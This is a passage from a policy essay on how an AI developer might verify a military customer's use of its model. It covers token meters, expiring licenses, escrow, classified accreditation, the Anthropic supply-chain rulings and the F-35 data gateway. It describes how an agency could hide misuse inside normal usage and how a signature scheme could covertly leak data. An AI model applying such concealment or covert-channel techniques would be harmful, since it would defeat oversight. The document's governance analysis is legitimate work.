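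The meter could also limit the screening. With a license for 8 billion tokens a month, the office would have 2 billion to spare each month, enough to screen 4 million records. But at that rate it could screen all 100 million in 25 months without exceeding the license. It could also use ordinary software to narrow the list to a million people first. Screening them with the model would take 500 million tokens, about 8 percent of a normal month's use, which could easily be mistaken for the extra use of a busy week.

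The targeting decision accounts for less than a millionth of the month's tokens, and even a thousand such decisions would add less than 0.1 percent. A developer worried about autonomous weapons would therefore learn almost nothing from a token count.

A high usage count also doesn't show whether the use was permitted. Translating captured documents can use as many tokens as screening personal records, although the developer may permit one and forbid the other. Analysts who switched from asking questions to running AI agents might also increase their use ninefold without breaking any limit. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a design for governing AI agents in which hardware reports measurable facts and people elsewhere decide whether anyone was harmed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that even a guarantee processor could not determine whether someone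 was looking for software flaws to repair or exploit them.

Separate counts of input and output tokens would help a little. A translation is about as long as the original, whereas a screening program may read 490 tokens and return a ten-token score. A month with 49 billion input tokens and 1 billion output tokens would therefore not look like translation. The agency might still have been running a permitted search of foreign intelligence reports, though, and outsiders would learn more about its work from every extra count.

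Renewals can also reveal changes in an agency's activity. If an agency uses up a month's license in ten days and asks for another, the developer can infer that something urgent is happening. The agency could hide this by getting the same large license every month whether it needed it or not, but the spare tokens would leave more room for misuse.

The count may be most useful as a check on the log. If the counter shows 6 billion tokens and the log's entries add up to 5.2 billion, 800 million tokens are missing from the log, and an inspector can ask why. A token counter inside the enclave covers only the metered copy of the model. A cycle counter on the chip would also count work by a hidden second model on the same hardware, but converting cycles into expected tokens would be imprecise.

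### A slow off switch

The main objection to expiring licenses is that whoever signs them can stop the model by not signing a new one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls a general license requirement "effectively a remote off-switch" and says it is the only reliable kind, because a machine's owner can block a shutdown command but cannot forge a license signature.

A developer that signed monthly licenses could shut the system down within a month by refusing to renew. Military planners have practical reasons to object to this, in addition to the legal dispute over whether a developer may hold an operational veto. The developer might go bankrupt, disagree with a war or miss a delivery. An enemy might destroy the developer's signing keys, which Petrie notes could disable the chips permanently. Keeping backups in several places would protect against that, but each backup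 is another key that could be stolen and used to issue unlimited licenses.

Longer licenses would reduce the danger, because an agency with a one-year license would usually have months to find another supplier if a developer threatened not to renew. But the developer would give up timely control. Suppose the agency in the example received 96 billion tokens for the year instead of 8 billion a month. An office could screen all 100 million records in the first month, and the license would not run out until late in the eighth. The developer would see the jump much sooner in monthly reports of the count, but could not stop the use until the license ran out.

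An escrow agent, perhaps a cloud company or a retired judge with a security clearance, could also hold, say, 90 days' worth of licenses in reserve and release them if the developer refused to renew. Renewal could instead require signatures from any two of the developer, the agency and the escrow agent. This would prevent the developer from stopping the model alone and the agency from renewing its own license. But the agency and the escrow agent together could keep the model running over the developer's objection, even a justified one. The escrow agent might have to judge an alleged violation during a war, with little time and incomplete evidence. *Resourced Authority* treats custody of the signing key as essential to its whole scheme.

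Reserve licenses also create the stockpile that license designers try to prevent. Petrie suggests asking for proof that a customer has used its old licenses before issuing more. If the reserve licenses were numbered, the module could report when the agency used one, so the developer would at least find out afterwards. If each license had to answer a fresh random number from the chip, the developer could not sign licenses in advance, so the escrow agent would need a signing key.

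The counter could also report usage without ever blocking it, as most of Cisco's do. This removes the off switch and still provides the full count. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* likewise describes a version that only verifies, which would give nobody a new means of coercion. The drawback is that the agency could stop sending reports and keep using the model. When renewal depends on a report, the agency has a strong reason to send one. Without that condition, the developer can rely only on its contract to get reports.

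A middle course, which the same study calls a baseline ruleset, would always allow certain work, even without a license. An agency might have a permanent right to run the agreed model with the agreed classifier, and need a license only for other versions. The developer could then refuse to license new models, but it could not take away the old one or force a repair if someone found a way around the old classifier.

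For an air-gapped headquarters, a military customer would probably accept nothing stricter than a counter that reports use but never blocks it. Such a counter provides nearly all the evidence that an expiring license would. A blocking counter is easier to justify for a trial or an administrative office, where losing access would be inconvenient but not dangerous.

The military may itself want expiring keys on drones and other field devices, because a captured machine would soon stop working. The military could sign a short license for each mission, within a longer limit set by the developer, so the developer would learn nothing about individual missions. However, a drone delayed on its way home might lose access to its model in flight when the license expired.

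## What accreditation and supply-chain rules allow

A usage counter needs official permission to run on a classified system, and again each time a report leaves that system, even if it never blocks use. No American rule flatly forbids running the counter or releasing its reports. But the officials who give permission are accountable for leaks and outages, not for whether users keep to a developer's limits.

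### Who approves a classified system

A classified system may operate only after a senior official in the agency responsible for it, called the authorizing official, accepts its risks in writing. The Pentagon calls this acceptance an authorization to operate, and it is the current form of accreditation.

For years, Pentagon officials decided whether to accredit systems by following the seven steps of the Risk Management Framework. In September 2025 the department announced a successor, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, and criticized the old process for relying on static checklists. The new one has five phases (design, build, test, onboarding and operations) and relies more on automated monitoring while a system runs. The intelligence agencies accredit their systems under a separate rule, Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503.

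Both groups choose their safeguards, known as controls, from the same National Institute of Standards and Technology catalog, NIST SP 800-53. Under CNSSI 1253, an instruction for national security systems, they rate each system low, moderate or high on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each rating has its own list of required controls. A high integrity rating is a reason to use a log that nobody can alter. A command network would probably be rated high on availability, which is a reason to avoid any mechanism that can stop the model, such as an expiring license.

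Approval to use a commercial cloud takes two stages. The Defense Information Systems Agency first gives the cloud company a provisional authorization, and then the authorizing official of the office that wants to use the cloud approves that particular use. For secret data, the provisional authorization must be at Impact Level 6, which requires separate infrastructure and cleared staff. Approval at one level does not carry over to a higher one. In June 2025 the government cleared Claude for Levels 4 and 5, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described as the highest certification for unclassified work, but use on secret networks needed separate approval.

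Adding a reporting program after a system has been approved counts as a change to the system. Security staff have to assess the change, and they may have to send the whole package back to the authorizing official. Pentagon policy encourages officials to reuse each other's test results, but each official still decides for their own system. A developer that wants reports should therefore include the program in its first delivery, because adding it later may mean persuading a different official at every site.

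### Controls on logs, maintenance, exits and cryptography

Four groups of controls matter most to the mechanisms a developer might use.

| Subject | What the catalog asks for | Effect on a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Audit records (AU-9, AU-10) | Protection from alteration and deletion; for high ratings, cryptographic protection and proof of who did what | Supports a tamper-evident log inside the system |
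| Outside maintenance (MA-4, MA-5) | Approval, monitoring and a record of remote sessions; authorized or escorted technicians | Rules out an unsupervised connection |
| Boundary crossings (SC-7, AC-4) | A block on all traffic that nobody has approved; checks on data passing between networks | Requires an approved route for every report |
| Cryptography (SC-12, SC-13) | Approved algorithms and managed keys; the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the list for national security systems | Limits which hashes and signatures the mechanisms can use |

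The rules on audit records are the most favorable to verification. An agency already has to protect its logs from unauthorized changes, so a developer can offer a hash tree as a way to meet that requirement. The catalog also includes an optional control, AU-16, for coordinating audit records that pass between organizations, but it does not give a supplier any right to see them.

Maintenance is more awkward because when equipment that has held secrets breaks or reaches the end of its life, the agency normally has to wipe, destroy or keep it. So a developer probably could not take a jointly controlled key module back to its laboratory after a year to check for tampering, and the two sides would have to examine it on site.

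The cryptographic rules would change some of the designs. The NSA's current list of approved algorithms, CNSA 2.0, includes SHA-384 and SHA-512 for general use but not SHA-256. Switching a log of a million entries to SHA-384 would lengthen each proof from 640 bytes to 960, which hardly matters. Signatures are harder to change because the chip produces them. The NSA wants new equipment for classified systems to support quantum-resistant algorithms from January 2027, but AMD's and Intel's enclaves have generally signed their attestation reports with older elliptic-curve methods. An authorizing official could grant an exception on the grounds that the signature is meant to reassure the developer and does not protect the agency's secrets. But the developer would be asking for an exception to add a feature the agency never wanted.

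### How one monthly report gets out

Suppose the reporting program produces one small file a month. The file gives the month, the hashes of the model and the usage classifier, the number of tokens used, the number of confirmed violations as a broad range, the root of the log, and a signature. On its way out, it might pass through these steps:

1. A security officer compares each field with the agency's classification guide, which lists what is secret and at what level. If the guide does not cover token counts, an official with the authority to classify new information has to decide.
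2. The officer considers the fields together, and alongside the reports that have already gone out.
3. A technician recomputes the log's root and checks the file for malware and hidden data.
4. The contracting officer, who manages the agreement for the government, confirms that the developer is entitled to the report.
5. A data transfer agent, someone with authority to move files off the classified network, copies the report to approved media and records the transfer. In a cloud region, a cross-domain device could do this automatically. Such a device connects networks of different classification and passes only messages in a format that officials have approved.
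6. The developer checks the signature and compares the hashes with its own.

A refusal is most likely at the second step. Executive Order 13526, the main rule on classification, allows "classification by compilation", which means officials can classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something secret that none of them reveals alone. For example, if twelve military commands each reported a monthly token count, an outsider would learn very little from one figure of 6 billion. But a year of figures from all twelve would show what is normal for each, so a command whose count tripled in March would stand out. If the news then reported an operation in April, the outsider would know roughly how far ahead that command starts to prepare, and could watch for the same rise next time.

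An officer might therefore release the first five reports and correctly refuse the sixth, even though it looks like the others. The developer could not tell this refusal from one that hid a violation. To avoid this, the two sides should settle the classification of the whole series before the first report and record it in the guide.

One solution is to report a single total for all twelve commands, but this would make misuse harder to see. In the earlier example, screening 100 million personal records would multiply one command's total by more than nine but raise the combined total only from 72 billion tokens to 122 billion. Delaying the reports would hinder the developer less. A report sent six months late reveals little about current operations but can still reveal a surveillance program that has run for a year.

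The signature causes a separate problem in the third step, because nobody can tell by reading it whether it hides a message. The simplest standard form of traditional RSA allows only one valid signature per file, which leaves no room for a hidden message. ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant scheme on the NSA's list, allows many valid signatures per file, each about 4,600 bytes long, and a malicious program could leak data by choosing among them. As with a zero-knowledge proof, a trusted verifier inside the system could check the signature and release only the readable fields.

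#### Sending the report as a secret document

A developer working as a government contractor can receive classified reports if it holds a facility clearance and the staff who read them hold personal clearances and need the information for their work. According to the district court, the Pentagon's security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A report for cleared staff could be much more detailed than a public one, with separate figures for each command and descriptions of doubtful cases.

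The cleared staff could not pass this on to uncleared colleagues, including any who decide whether to renew the contract. The company and the agency could agree in advance that the cleared staff may always tell the board whether they found the month's report satisfactory. A "no" without reasons would be an uncomfortable basis for deciding on a large contract, but it would give the board more information than Anthropic had.

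The executive order also forbids officials from classifying information to conceal a violation of law or prevent embarrassment, and it lets anyone with authorized access challenge a classification. Both rules are of limited help, because a breach of a developer's use limit may not violate any law, and an official can usually find a genuine security reason to withhold an embarrassing document.

### "Any lawful use" and the right to data

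A contract could give the developer a right to reports, but Pentagon policy has made such contracts harder to get. An AI strategy memorandum issued by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on January 9, 2026, requires an "any lawful use" provision in every contract through which the department buys AI services.

This policy restricts which uses a supplier may forbid, but not what it may learn about them. A developer could accept every lawful use and still ask for a monthly token count, perhaps to calculate its bill. The policy does, however, change what a report would check. If the law is the only limit left, someone has to decide whether each doubtful use was legal, and the department will want its own lawyers to do that. A monthly count of unlawful uses would then include only those the lawyers had already found.

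The rules on data are another obstacle. The Pentagon's standard clause for cloud services, which dates from 2015, bars a contractor from looking at government data without authorization. It also covers data that the contractor creates or obtains by processing government data, which seems to include usage counts. The contractor may use such data only to manage the service, unless the contracting officer approves another purpose in writing. Passing the counts to a company's policy team to check a use limit would probably need that approval. A developer should therefore write the usage report, its recipients and its purpose into the contract.

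Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did this, because the "System Oversight" section of its amendment, the part most likely to cover logs and reports, is redacted. The disputed document with the clause on refusal rates doesn't resolve the question either.

An unclassified report showing a confirmed violation would be especially valuable in a lawsuit, because it would give the developer evidence it could bring to court. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent a court from resolving a contract claim, the court should generally leave the parties where they were. A developer that accused an agency of breaching a use limit could likewise be left without a remedy if all its evidence was secret.

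### The case for sole government control

The government's objections would apply even to a supplier it liked. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic its concerns were "understandable", but also said the department had other suppliers that "would never hold any veto power" over it.

The argument for this position is democratic. Voters choose the president, Congress funds the military and writes the laws that govern it, and courts can review what it does. Nobody elected the executives of an AI company, and they can change its policies, sell the company or move to a competitor. If they may check how the military uses a tool, they gain influence over decisions that belong to the public. The argument applies even to a company with excellent judgment, because it would still lack the authority.

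The military also needs to know that its tools will work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, declared in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had described an exceptions procedure at a December 2025 meeting that would have required the department to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. An officer under missile attack cannot wait for a company to return a call. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, likewise argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government.

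Usage reports can give a supplier leverage even when they arrive after the fact. The military needs new models every few months, and a developer that disliked what it read could decline to supply the next one. Commanders who knew this might avoid lawful uses that they expected the developer to dislike. Foreign spies would also want the reports. Eight suppliers might each hold records of how American forces use AI, and an intruder who stole several sets could combine them.

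Finally, inspectors general, congressional committees and, for some surveillance, a special court already oversee the government. Their members or staff can see classified information without any new device. A developer's check would duplicate their work, and the developer would know much less about the circumstances.

This argument is very strong against real-time permission and against a license that can stop a model during an operation, but less convincing against a delayed, approved report. On the disputed procedure, the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policy. The existing overseers mostly check whether the government followed the law, and they have no duty to enforce a promise to a company. An agency could answer most of the democratic objection by sending the detailed report to its inspector general and only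 a summary to the developer. The concern about leverage would remain, because a developer with enough information to enforce a limit could also use it to threaten to leave.

### Two supply-chain laws and two rulings

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two laws with similar wording, and the courts reached opposite results.

The older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California set aside the designation under this law. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond and had no sound basis for calling it a supply-chain risk. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It also did not seem to fear sabotage. On March 4, the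 day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It refers to "any person", so the government does not have to identify an adversary. On September 25 a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under this law. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted by the news site Bot Mutiny in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

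The majority reached this conclusion partly by relying on dictionary definitions. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under those definitions, a company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the model to deny its use. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, calls this a troubling precedent. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that Congress's own words point to different threats from those the court derived from dictionary definitions.

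Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the same list of verbs, which includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", as describing "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". On that reading, the law does not cover a contractor that honestly enforces a restriction the government dislikes. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, Henderson thought Anthropic did fall within the definition, but the summary probably omits a "not" by mistake, because the passages that CCIA and Bot Mutiny quote show the opposite.

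The two rulings can both stand. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but that they did not control its own case. On October 13 Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, either before the same panel or before all its active judges. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to its petition as quoted by Bot Mutiny in *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. If it does, its reading of the law could replace the panel's.

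#### What Anthropic's lack of access was worth

Anthropic defended itself in both courts by stressing that it could not access a deployed model. In California, this argument defeated the Pentagon's main theory, that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during an operation.

It helped much less in Washington. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

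A developer that adopted usage reports would partly give up this defense, because it could no longer tell a judge that it knew nothing about how the government used its model. It could still show that it had no way to change or stop the model, which was the more important point in California. Unlike an expiring license, a report carried out of the classified system on a disc gives the developer information but no control.

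### Could a reporting device count against its maker?

The newer law also covers, in a phrase that the older one lacks, the risk that someone may "extract data" so as to "surveil" or otherwise manipulate the use of a product. A usage report takes data off a classified system so that the developer can watch how the agency uses the model. If motive is irrelevant, as the majority held, the secretary could exclude a developer because its product sends it usage reports.

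The wording fits uncomfortably well, but the argument depends on who extracts the data. If an official reads each report, approves it and hands it to a courier, it is more natural to say that the agency disclosed the data. If the developer's software sends reports over a network by itself, or in a form the agency cannot read, "extract" is quite accurate.

Disclosure offers a vendor some protection, but Anthropic's experience suggests that vendors shouldn't rely on it. Anthropic's two usage limits were never secret. The Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to a usage policy that contained them, and the department gave Anthropic its clearance while they were in force. Anthropic was still designated a supply-chain risk once the secretary's policy changed. The government could likewise withdraw its consent to a reporting device, and the secretary could then call the device a risk even if the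 previous administration had requested it.

The argument about motive is less settled than the ruling might suggest. The panel had to interpret "manipulate" and "deny" because the dispute was about a developer restricting its model. It did not have to decide whether a report made openly and by agreement "extracts" data. A later court could rely on dictionary definitions, as the panel did, or it could decide that "extract" refers to theft because it appears among "sabotage" and "maliciously". A disclosed device clearly falls outside the law on Henderson's reading, and also on Anthropic's, because Anthropic argued that Congress was concerned with hostile states and other bad actors.

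So the law seriously threatens a device that can transmit without approval, but probably poses only a modest threat to a report that the agency itself releases. A careful contract would describe each report as the agency's own disclosure and let the agency switch the device off without stopping the model. Under the law, it also matters whether a less intrusive measure could deal with the risk, and switching off the device would be an obvious one. The developer could not be sure that a court would require that measure, though. In Anthropic's case, the majority let the secretary make "a clean break" and did not require a detailed inquiry into every use of Claude.

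A developer's more ordinary risk is losing sales, because the Pentagon does not need a supply-chain law to avoid a product it dislikes. Even Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. If seven competitors offer a model with no reporting device, an official who finds the device troublesome can buy from one of them.

### The F-35's reports to its maker

Governments have already argued with a supplier about a military product that sends data back to the company. The F-35 fighter came with a logistics system called ALIS, which tracks faults, spare parts and maintenance. Each squadron's computers send data to a national hub, which passes data to a central system run by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, in Fort Worth, Texas. The data helps Lockheed predict failures and supply parts to the whole fleet.

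Some foreign buyers worried about what else it revealed. Maintenance records can show how often a country's jets fly and how many are ready for combat. In 2017 an adviser at Norway's defense ministry said the countries using the jet needed a filter to keep sensitive data from being sent to Lockheed. The following year, the Pentagon gave Lockheed a contract worth about $26 million to develop a "Sovereign Data Gateway" to let partner countries review and block messages.

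The episode shows that a government may accept regular reports to a manufacturer about a frontline weapon if it controls what data leaves and gets something in return, which for Norway was repairs to its jets. A usage report that only checks a promise offers an agency no such benefit, so a developer should try to combine it with something useful. The same file could include error rates that help the developer fix the model, or show the agency that a contractor has installed the wrong classifier.

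The precedent is a weaker guide to whether agencies will report honestly. Lockheed did not need to suspect its customers of hiding faults, since a country that withheld maintenance data mostly harmed itself. But an agency that blocks a usage report may be hiding the one fact the developer wants. A gateway used for verification should therefore let the agency withhold a field only if the report shows that it was withheld. If the violation count is marked "withheld", the developer at least learns that someone decided to withhold it, and the contract can require a cleared inspector to find out why.
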